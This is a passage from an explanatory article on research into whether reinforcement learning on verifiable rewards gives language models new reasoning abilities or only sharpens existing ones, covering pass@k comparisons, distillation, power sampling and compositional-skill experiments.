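| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

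Yue and colleagues emphasise that pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Their results on new problems show that this is partly due to training for too long on the same problems. With 128 problems per step, the model went through the training set about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose 16 points on the training problems but only three on new ones, where pass@256 also fell by more than four points.

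Over the first 150 steps, pass@1 on new problems more than doubled, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Three of the other algorithms finished 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model's pass@256 on new problems. These runs are therefore good evidence that training on a small, fixed set of problems did not extend what the model could solve, but weaker evidence that training has to shrink it.

Sampling 32 solutions per problem during training, instead of eight, slightly reduced the base model's lead at large k. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's also helped slightly. The base model stayed ahead in both cases, so loss of variety explains only part of the difference.

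### Why distillation raises the whole curve

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by the much larger R1. Yue and colleagues compared this distilled model with the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and with Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained from the same original by reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored well above the original at every k and could solve problems that the original failed on every try.

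RLVR can reward a solution only after the model has produced it, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of eight wrong solutions. In distillation, by contrast, the teacher supplies the solution. The loss is greatest on the tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability, so training changes the student most where the teacher's solution differs most from what the student would have written.

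If Yue and colleagues are right, new ability has to come from outside the model, so a model training on its own long reasoning, with no stronger teacher, would not gain any. But distillation doesn't show how R1 itself became a good teacher. R1 may have learned its methods in pretraining, as the sceptical view implies, or reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's scale may have created some of them. Yue and colleagues said on their website that they were comparing R1-Zero with its base model to find out.

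Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, found a similar contrast by looking inside the models. They studied nine pairs of a base model and a reasoning model derived from it. Reinforcement learning produced the reasoning model in four pairs, distillation in four, and a mixture of the two in one.

They first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, based on the model's internal activity as it wrote them. The kinds correspond to moves such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each move, they then looked for a category vector, a fixed set of numbers that makes the base model perform the move when added to its internal activity.

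The last step was to build a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. The program intervenes only when the two models would choose different next tokens. It then uses the reasoning model's internal activity to determine which move is needed and adds the vector for that move to the base model. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have been able to make the moves and needed only a signal for when to make them.

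For the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. It steered only around 5 to 12% of the tokens. For the distilled pairs, it closed 11% of the gap on average, and almost none for the two smallest. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

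All four models trained purely by reinforcement learning come from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the result may not hold for every training recipe. The hybrid also needs the reasoning model throughout the solution to spot each disagreement and choose the move, so much of the skill is still in the reasoning model. Knowing when to backtrack is a large part of being good at mathematics, and a student who learned it would usually get credit for learning something.

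### Tracing the behaviour to pretraining

Base models can reconsider their work without any reinforcement learning. This behavior impressed people when it appeared as the "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training, because nobody had rewarded the model for it. In the solution about the 900 residents, the base model Qwen2.5-7B first arrives at a negative number of people. It then writes that "there is an error in our calculations" and starts again, twice, before it reaches 73. Yue and colleagues cite several other studies that found the same kind of reflection in base models.

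The base models presumably learned to correct themselves from text in which people, or other AI models, do so. This is hard to check because Alibaba has not published the synthetic mathematics and code it used to pretrain Qwen. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on data they chose.

Their data included up to three large collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable style. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as code, each in its own format, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary English. After pretraining, the models wrote in a mixture of these styles. Zhao and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems and tracked which style the models used.

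A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections switched almost completely to TinyGSM's style during its first pass through the problems, when it also made most of its accuracy gain. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, it kept some of the other styles and reached about the same pass@1, with no loss of pass@64.

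Reinforcement learning usually settled on the most accurate style, even if it was rare at first. In one run, 62% of a model's solutions were initially in OpenMathInstruct1's style and 28% in TinyGSM's, but training still settled on TinyGSM's. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, training settled on that style instead, although it was less accurate, and the model ended up worse. So the pretraining data determined which styles were available and could also lead reinforcement learning to settle on a less accurate one. Model size also had an effect, with the billion-weight models tending to settle on ordinary English.

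This is about as direct as evidence for sharpening gets, since Zhao and colleagues knew everything the models had read. But some of their results don't fit the idea that training only selects a style. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone still improved, even though it had no other collection's style to abandon. After training on the easy problems of GSM8K, the billion-weight models also gained 4 to 10 points on MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. On AIME, pass@1 hardly moved but pass@64 rose, the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. The largest gains on MATH500 went to models whose pretraining had included similar problems, so pretraining still mattered a great deal.

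### Getting the gains without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model, sampling from the model differently should sharpen it without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the base model's probability for each complete solution to a power α = 4, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. A solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

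A low temperature does something similar to each token as the model writes it, but the results can be very different. Suppose a solution must begin with step A or step B. Step A has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one solution. Step B has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three, each with an overall probability of 0.2.

- At a temperature of ¼, the program raises the probabilities of the first steps to the fourth power, 0.4⁴ against 0.6⁴, and picks B about 84% of the time.
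- Under the power distribution, it raises the probabilities of the complete solutions, so A has a weight of 0.4⁴ and B has 3 × 0.2⁴. It picks A about 84% of the time.

The first method follows the step that looks best at the time, while the second favours a step that leads to one very likely solution. Karan and Du argue that the second method helps with reasoning because an early step that looks good can commit the model to unlikely continuations.

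Nobody can list every possible solution to do this calculation exactly, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method from the 1950s:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. A program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program either keeps the new version or goes back to the old one, depending on their probabilities.
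4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats. Later rewrites can start anywhere, including in earlier blocks.

The program accepts a new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

Here p is the base model's probability for the text, and q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old one. The q terms correct for some rewrites being proposed more often than others. The program never checks whether the answer is right, so the method needs no verifier, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

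Karan and Du compared it with GRPO training on MATH. Besides MATH500, they tested the models on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems from the Codex work, and on GPQA, a set of advanced multiple-choice science questions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per problem:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
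| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on the kind of problem used in GRPO's training, and beat it at programming. It also kept the base model's variety, with a higher pass@k than GRPO on MATH500 for every k above 1. I find the row above it more striking, where lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, gave two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500. A good part of what looks like learned reasoning on this benchmark therefore comes from making the model less random.

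The largest advantage that Karan and Du report for power sampling over GRPO, nearly 60 points on HumanEval, is less impressive than it sounds because the GRPO training run had gone badly. It barely improved the MATH500 score of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and cut the model's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

All the rewriting takes a lot of computation. Karan and Du estimate that their method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and this extra work recurs with every question, whereas training happens once. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed another way to reduce the computation in *Sample Where You Struggle*. They argue that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few clustered decision points, where the next token is uncertain, so they concentrate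 the rewriting there. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that a hybrid needs help with only a small share of its tokens.

Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it on a newer base model, Qwen3-4B, with the same power and number of rewrites. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for always taking the most probable token. It also left 22% of responses without a final answer, up from 12%.

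Sharpening a model's output distribution can help only if its most probable solutions tend to be correct. That seems to be true on MATH500 and much less true on AIME. Reinforcement learning has an advantage here, because the verifier adds information that the base model lacks. If the model produces a correct but improbable solution even once during training, the verifier marks it correct and GRPO makes it more likely, while power sampling would tend to discard it.

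### How far the claim reaches

Yue and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning can never teach a language model to reason in new ways, although many people have taken the crossing curves to mean this. When the question came up on their website, they answered, "No, we're not making such a strong claim," and they did not rule out that larger models and more training data would change the result. They also said that RLVR is useful in practice, since most users want a right answer on the first try.

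Most of their mathematics comparisons used models trained only on MATH and GSM8K. Nathan Lambert, quoted by The Decoder, considers these datasets useful for experiments that change one ingredient at a time, but "not great for showing the fundamental limits of RL training." If a model already solves most of its training problems in a few tries, training is unlikely to produce new methods, even if the same algorithm could do so on harder problems.

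The latest version of the paper adds a test that partly answers this objection. It uses Magistral Medium, which Mistral made by applying reinforcement learning to Mistral Medium 3 without showing it another model's reasoning. According to *Magistral* (2025), the company's report, the developers added harder problems and removed solved ones as the model improved. Its AIME 2024 accuracy rose by nearly 50 points. Yue and colleagues compared Magistral Medium with Mistral Medium 3 and found that their conclusion still held. They describe Magistral as close to the frontier, which was fair in mid-2025 but is no longer true. They also leave open whether the pattern would hold if developers spent as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

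In a talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community. They also offered an explanation for why Go programs invent new strategies and these models apparently do not. They estimated that there are around 10^768 possibilities to explore in Go, compared with 10^10,000 for a language model writing a long text. RLVR therefore needs pretraining to make the first successes possible, but pretraining also limits the search. Text that differs greatly from the base model's typical output is usually nonsense, so the verifier marks it wrong and training pushes the model back toward what it already does.

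Most of their suggestions for getting past this limit change where the training text comes from. Developers could train on more varied problems at the edge of the model's ability, reward progress partway through a solution, or have the model build on its best earlier attempts. They could also let it work over many turns with tools and outside information. A model that runs a program and reads the output can base its next step on facts that were never in its weights.

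## The case that training builds new abilities from old ones

A base model can be good at every operation a problem needs and still fail every attempt in a pass@k test, because it almost never performs the operations in the right order. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning can teach the model that order, so that it starts to solve problems it had almost no chance of solving before, without learning any new operation.

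This can happen even when the hard problems give no training signal. Suppose a problem requires the same kind of shortcut four times, and the model has a 2% chance of taking it each time. The model solves the problem about once in six million tries, so almost every GRPO group contains no successes. On an easier problem that needs the shortcut only once, the model succeeds 2% of the time, and about 15% of groups of eight contain a success. If training on the easier problems raises that chance to 80%, the model will solve the harder one 41% of the time without having trained on it.

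Training only raised the probability of a step that the model already took occasionally, so it is fair to describe the change in that step as sharpening. But the chance of a complete solution rose from one in six million to two in five, which counts as acquisition if the standard is what the model can do in practice. To test whether training works this way, researchers need to know which steps a model had already learned. That is nearly impossible with a model pretrained on much of the internet, so most of the evidence comes from invented tasks.

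### Combining string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each function changes a string of letters, for example by reversing it or removing repeated neighbouring letters. The functions had meaningless names, such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did.

The first stage taught the functions one at a time. The model read a function's code and worked out its output for a given string. Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, with the code removed from the examples, so it had to store each function's behaviour in its weights.

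In the second stage, the model had to combine functions when given only their names. If one function removes repeated neighbours and another reverses the string, "tiheass" becomes "tiheas" and then "saehit". Training used a variant of GRPO, with a reward only for the correct final string. Yuan and colleagues divided the functions into two sets, trained the model on combinations from one set and tested it on combinations from the other. The model had learned all the test functions in the first stage but had never practised combining them.

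| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Yuan and colleagues found that training a model on single functions raised its accuracy on them to about 90% but hardly helped with combinations. Training on pairs, with or without single functions mixed in, also improved accuracy on longer combinations that the model had never trained on, from 5% to around 30% for three functions and from 1% to 15% for four.

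Rejection fine-tuning started from the same model and used the same pairs, yet it did badly even on new pairs. The comparison is not perfectly even, because reinforcement learning drew fresh solutions before every update, while rejection fine-tuning did so only between rounds. But fresh solutions gave only a modest advantage in *DeepSeekMath*, and the gap here is 49 points.

Yuan and colleagues also repeated the test behind the sceptical view. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over its starting point shrank as the number of tries increased, but on harder combinations it grew. With five functions, the lead rose from 4 points on a single try to about 25 points with 1,024 tries.

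In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier negative results may come mainly from unsuitable evaluations, which used tasks the base model already did well on. This probably explains some of the crossing curves, but not all, since the base model also caught up with Magistral, which had trained on harder problems.

Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the responses to three-function problems by type of error. In the models without reinforcement learning on pairs, more than half of the failures ignored the combination, for instance by working out one function and stopping. More than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no responses ignored the combination, and 28% were correct. Most of the incorrect responses got the structure right but made a mistake in a single function. The exact shares depend on Gemini's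 judgement, but the shift is too large for that to matter much.

### Combination as a transferable skill

If the model had learned something general about combining operations, it should do better on other tasks too. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 by adding 18 to 95 and subtracting 14.

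The researchers first used rejection fine-tuning to teach a model the basics of two tasks, string functions and Countdown number puzzles. It then solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. On four-number puzzles, the model trained on pairs reached about 6%, while the others stayed near zero. None of the models had practised Countdown with reinforcement learning. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely, so the skill of combining was useful only when the model already knew the basics of the new task.

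*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) withheld certain patterns of calculation from training on Countdown and compared 1,024 responses per problem before and after reinforcement learning. The base model had little or no ability to identify when a problem needed a withheld pattern, but the trained model had learned to do so without any training signal on those patterns.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, returned to the string task and found that reinforcement learning on combined functions can also improve a model's use of each function alone. They trained a model only on chains of three functions, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and tested it on single functions. The reinforcement learning raised its score by about 44 points. On new chains of four functions, the model scored 4.8% after imitation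 alone. Adding reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount on three-function chains raised it to 42.6%.

Kong and colleagues attribute this to the variety of sequences a model tries in reinforcement learning. Worked examples tend to show an operation in the same few settings, so a model can imitate the whole sequence without learning where one operation ends and the next begins. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different sequences, and the reward shows which operations still work when the steps around them change.

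Other tasks give similar results. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families to insert and delete items in data structures such as arrays. Practising single operations did not reliably help models with sequences of operations, but practising sequences helped with both sequences and single operations. Models given supervised training on computer-generated worked solutions did well on problems of the lengths used in training but much worse on longer ones, where models trained with reinforcement learning held up better.

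*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies to test whether a model could combine facts stored in its weights with facts in its context. Supervised training on the combined task gave 90% accuracy on familiar facts and reasoning paths but only 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed much of this gap, provided the model had first mastered each kind of reasoning separately. In the final abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend teaching basic skills before using reinforcement learning.

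### Chains of school problems

String functions are very different from mathematics. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that are somewhat closer, linking ordinary GSM8K problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next. In one example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour for 50 minutes, or $10. A wallet costs ten times that, and Betty has half the money and receives another $45, so she still needs $5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The verifier checks only the final number.

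Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of single problems. If the only difficulty were getting each problem right, it should have solved 0.828², or 68.5%, of two-problem chains. It solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues explain the shortfall with a second factor, σ, for how reliably the model carries results forward. In their simplified model, the chance of still being correct after step j is

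s_j = p × σ_j × s_{j−1}

where p is the chance of solving a single problem. The figures for two-problem chains imply that σ₂ was about 0.51 at the start. Reinforcement learning on single problems raised p but left σ₂ at about 0.49. After training on chains of one to five problems, in order of length, it was about 0.79. This is a rough measure, since changing the numbers can also make a problem harder, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from linking the problems rather than from solving each one.

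Accuracy on five-problem chains rose from 3.6% to 9.8%. On chains of eight, longer than any in training, it rose from zero to 2.2%. When each model had 128 tries, the trained model stayed well ahead of the original on chains of six to eight, but training on single problems gave no such lead. On AIME 2024, the average score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after the usual training on single GSM8K problems. This gain is fewer than two problems out of 30, from a very low start, but it came from training only on school arithmetic.

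The order of training mattered. A model trained only on five-problem chains did worse on them than it had before training, because it rarely earned a reward. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with chain length when training directly on long chains, but only polynomially when the length increases gradually.

Partial credit is another way to get a first training signal. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) took programming tasks on which the starting model had failed every try and rewarded it for the share of unit tests passed. The model then solved tasks completely on occasion, though still less than 1% of the time. Next, the paper switched to rewarding only complete solutions. Almost nothing changed for about 450 steps, then the model suddenly found the key strategy, and pass@k eventually rose by nearly 100 points.

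### A model whose every step can be checked

These experiments share a weakness because their models had already been pretrained on a great deal of text. Llama's pretraining data surely included nested function calls, so reinforcement learning may have revived an ability the model already had. Training on thousands of single-function examples may even have suppressed that ability for a while.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, raise the first of these objections and avoid it by pretraining a small transformer from scratch. The task uses only an alphabet of 20 letters and a set of rewriting rules. Each letter can expand into one to three strings of two to six letters, and any of those strings can contract back into the letter. No two letters share a string, so a contraction always has one correct result.

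The pretraining data consisted of random chains of expansions and contractions that applied one rule at a time. Each line contained the word before the change, the rule and the resulting word. The model therefore learned the individual rules, but the data contained no examples of two rules merged into one step.

For the reasoning task, a program repeatedly expanded a single letter into a word. The model had to contract the word back to the original letter, writing out its steps in no more than 256 tokens. On the easiest problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time fitted within this limit. Each higher level of difficulty needed one more step, so the step-by-step solution no longer fitted. To solve the harder problems, the model had to find a shorter way of writing a solution.

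Suppose "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a". The word "bae" then takes two steps:

1. bae → bc, by contracting "ae" to "c".
2. bc → a, by contracting "bc" to "a".

A model that knows where these steps lead can write bae → a in one line and save the tokens that a second line would take. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a macro contraction. In a parallel contraction, the model applies two unrelated rules at once. If "dff" contracts to "b", the model can turn "dffae" directly into "bc". The researchers count any other unfamiliar rewrite as spurious, meaning the rules don't support it.

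Before reinforcement learning, the model solved few of the problems that exceeded its limit, however often it tried. There were five levels of these, with 16 problems each:

| Tries per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO. Of the training problems, 60% fitted within the limit, 20% were one step over and 20% were two steps over. The model received a reward of 1 if its lines were in the right format, followed on from one another and ended with the correct letter. Nothing in the reward checked whether the rewrites were valid. After this training, the model solved problems from the two hardest levels with only 16 tries.

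The model's recorded steps show that it first improved mostly at using single rules. Macro contractions began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions came later. By the end, most of the macro contractions in the model's solutions had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was mostly reusing shortcuts it had already found.

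This resembles the rare-shortcut calculation. Training on easier problems rewarded the model for shortcuts, which it then used on problems it had almost no chance of solving before. R1-Zero's solutions grew longer as it improved, whereas this small transformer learned to do in one step what had previously taken two or more. If the base model had been allowed more than 256 tokens, it might have solved many of these problems one rule at a time, so training gave it a shorter method for a kind of puzzle that it partly knew how to solve.

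### Why failed solutions are useful

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model by rejection fine-tuning, with the same kind of prompts and the same number of samples per prompt. The model improved faster at first than it did under GRPO, but then levelled off, while the GRPO-trained model kept improving. Rejection fine-tuning produced many unfamiliar rewrites, but most were spurious, whereas a growing share of those produced under GRPO were valid.

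A short calculation suggests why. Suppose n solutions in a group of G are correct. The average reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G−n))/G, so GRPO gives these advantages:

- each correct solution: √((G−n)/n)
- each wrong solution: −√(n/(G−n))

Now take some feature of a solution, such as a particular shortcut, that appears in k⁺ of the correct solutions and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of all the solutions that contain it gives

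√((G−n)/n) × k⁺ − √(n/(G−n)) × k⁻ = √(n(G−n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G−n))

The square root on the right is positive when the group contains both successes and failures, so the sign depends on whether the shortcut is more common among the successes or the failures. Rejection fine-tuning has no equivalent of the second fraction because it throws the failures away.

With eight solutions, two of them correct, the square root is √12, or about 3.46. Suppose a useful shortcut appears in both successes and one failure, and a spurious one appears in one success and four failures:

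| Shortcut | Share of successes | Share of failures | Total under GRPO | Under rejection fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 2/2 | 1/6 | +2.89 | Model imitates it in both successes |
| Spurious | 1/2 | 4/6 | −0.58 | Model imitates it in one success |

Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every line of the one successful attempt that contains the spurious shortcut, including the shortcut itself. GRPO also raises the shortcut's probability when it trains on that attempt, but the four failed attempts lower it by more, so the net effect is to make the shortcut less likely.

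GRPO does not identify which step was responsible for the outcome, though. If the spurious shortcut had appeared in only two of the six failures, it would have been more common among the successes than among the failures, and GRPO would have reinforced it. The method filters steps statistically, so it needs many groups to separate useful steps from ones that happened to accompany them. The calculation also leaves out GRPO's limits on each update and how changing one token affects others.

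Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning on fresh solutions changes the weights in the same direction as ordinary reinforcement learning, so imitation has a sound training target. Training the model on its successes makes the steps typical of them more likely relative to everything else it might write. The two methods differ when groups are small, as they were here, with four solutions each, and when the model trains repeatedly on the same groups. This fits the results, in which imitation was strong at first and weaker later.

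Kong and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by looking at probabilities instead of counts. In their analysis, a step appears more often in successful solutions than in the model's output as a whole if the model takes the step only some of the time and solutions that include it succeed more often than those that don't. The model must sometimes solve the training problem, but it does not need to have solved the harder problems where the step will later be useful.

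### Shortcuts in Boolean circuits

Abdulsalam and colleagues then tested a pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, on Boolean circuits. Each circuit is a series of gates that take true-or-false values and compute new ones, and the model has to simplify the circuit as far as possible. An XOR gate outputs true only when its two inputs differ, so B XOR B is always false, and A XOR (B XOR B) equals A. A model working one gate at a time first reduces B XOR B to false and then reduces A XOR false to A, while a shortcut goes straight to A.

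A supervised stage taught the model what the gates did and how to remove them one at a time, but showed it none of the shortcuts. Unfamiliar symbols replaced the gates' usual names, and the variables had new names in every problem, so the model could not memorise a shortcut as a fixed piece of text. GRPO then rewarded it for correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

The test had 40 new circuits at each of four levels, with step-by-step solutions that were one, two, three or four lines too long. With 16 tries per problem, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at these levels. A program checked every step of these solutions and found them all valid, so the model was not reaching right answers through invalid shortcuts.

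It used some shortcuts much more successfully than others:

| Shortcut | Required in training | Applied correctly, out of circuits where it was possible |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The third row is the best evidence that the model had learned something reusable. No training problem required that shortcut, but the model had learned to replace Y XOR Y with "false" inside other expressions, and an OR gate with one input fixed at "false" outputs the other input. The model never used the last shortcut, which contains no part that is always true or always false. It could extend what it had learned to a similar shortcut but did not find a different kind of simplification. The drop from 27 circuits to 4 also shows how quickly its ability to combine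 shortcuts ran out.

### From invented tasks to ordinary mathematics

In the rewriting task, a problem counts as out of reach if the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at it. A model with a success rate of one in a thousand would still fail that many times in a row more than a third of the time. The combined result for the two hardest levels is stronger evidence, because the model failed all 32,768 attempts. Its average success rate on those problems was probably below one in 10,000, which is too low for it to find the solutions in practice.

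The invented tasks also make combination unusually easy to learn, because the basic operations are few and separate and the training problems are built to require combining them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real reasoning is less tidy. Results vary even on invented tasks. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no gain on combined problems unless the earlier supervised training had included some combinations. Qu cites work by Qin and colleagues on mathematical problem solving in which reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at carrying out plans they already knew, but weak planning still limited them on less familiar problems.

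Kong and colleagues looked for signs of recombination in ordinary mathematics by comparing two versions of Qwen3-4B on 643 problems. They labelled each step with the skill it used, such as setting up an equation or splitting a problem into cases. The version with more reasoning training used a wider variety of short skill sequences. This would be expected if training had taught it to recombine skills, but the other version may have been able to produce all of the same sequences.

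*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) made a more direct comparison and found no such effect. It examined published mathematics models and collected 195 cases in which the trained model solved a problem that its base model had finished with a wrong answer. Language models compared a sample of the paired solutions, looking for steps that used a principle or method absent from the other solution. They judged that 46% of the trained models' solutions and 50% of the base models' contained such a step. One of the researchers then checked some of these steps without knowing which model had written them, and confirmed 10 of 26 from the trained models and 9 of 19 from the base models.

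If reinforcement learning had taught these models new methods, they should have come out ahead. But at least two of them, DeepScaleR and Open-RS3, started from a small model distilled from R1, which had already learned from a much stronger reasoner. They also trained on ordinary collections of mathematics problems, not ones designed to require new combinations of skills. Yuan and colleagues would expect little new ability from such training, since their own model learned almost nothing about combining string functions from practising them one at a time.

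## What repeated sampling reveals about ability

Both sides of the dispute rely on pass@k. Sceptics cite problems that a base model solves at least once in hundreds of tries, while their opponents cite problems that it fails every time. Both arguments need a limit on how many tries the model can take for a solution to count as within its ability, and that limit can't be derived mathematically.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million tries. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the problem 12% of the time.

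| Chance per step | Chance of a complete solution | pass@256 | pass@1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.02% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 1 in 27,351 | 0.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 1,253 | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 87 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 8 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Even before training, the model could have produced the solution, but so rarely that a researcher who allows 256 tries will conclude that training created a new ability. One who allows ten million will see the model succeed and conclude that training only made an existing ability more reliable. That conclusion is technically correct but has little practical importance, because at 5,000 tokens per solution, a million tries at one problem take five billion tokens, and something still has to pick out the right answer.

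The table also shows how gradual improvement can look sudden. When the chance of getting each step right rises from 0.7 to 0.8, pass@256 rises from 18% to 95%.

The number of tries also limits what a run of failures can show. After n failures in a row, the highest success rate consistent with the result at the 95% level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about one success in 86 tries for n = 256 and one in 2,700 for n = 8,192.

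### Lucky guesses

With many samples, a model can also get the right answer by guessing. A program that ignored the question and guessed a random whole number from 0 to 999 on each try would find the correct answer to a given AIME problem within 1,024 tries 64% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter version of pass@k called CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same formula but counts a solution only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. Suppose a model writes 1,024 solutions to a problem, four reach the right answer, and only one of those four has correct reasoning. Its pass@256 on that problem is 68%, but its CoT-Pass@256 is 25%.

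Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had trained from it with reinforcement learning. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each one several times. They then counted the sound solutions under three rules, which required approval from at least one, most, or all of the judgements. They also checked some of the hardest cases themselves.

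With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model as k grew, as in Yue and colleagues' curves. With the stricter count, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 tries. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised their answers.

The result did not extend to the other three test sets. On MATH500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the base model already found sound solutions within a few tries. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because its training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

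Guessing probably explains a good part of the crossing on AIME, but not the crossing in general. Yue and colleagues judged most of the base model's rare successes sound, and their curves also crossed on programming problems, where guessing rarely works. The AI judge can also make mistakes, and with a thousand tries per problem, even a few wrong approvals can matter. It had to reject incomplete reasoning, which may have counted against the base model, because its solutions are much shorter and a short solution can skip steps without being a guess. In a separate test on AIME 2024, the base model's responses averaged about 1,200 tokens and the trained model's about 6,900.

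Wen and colleagues also show that rewarding only the final answer should improve the reasoning, by the same statistical filtering that favours useful shortcuts over spurious ones. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound. Sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26, and in a large GRPO group a sound solution gets an average advantage of +1.46 and an unsound one gets −0.36. The filtering is slow, though. When they repeated the training, the model soon answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

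### Problems gained and lost

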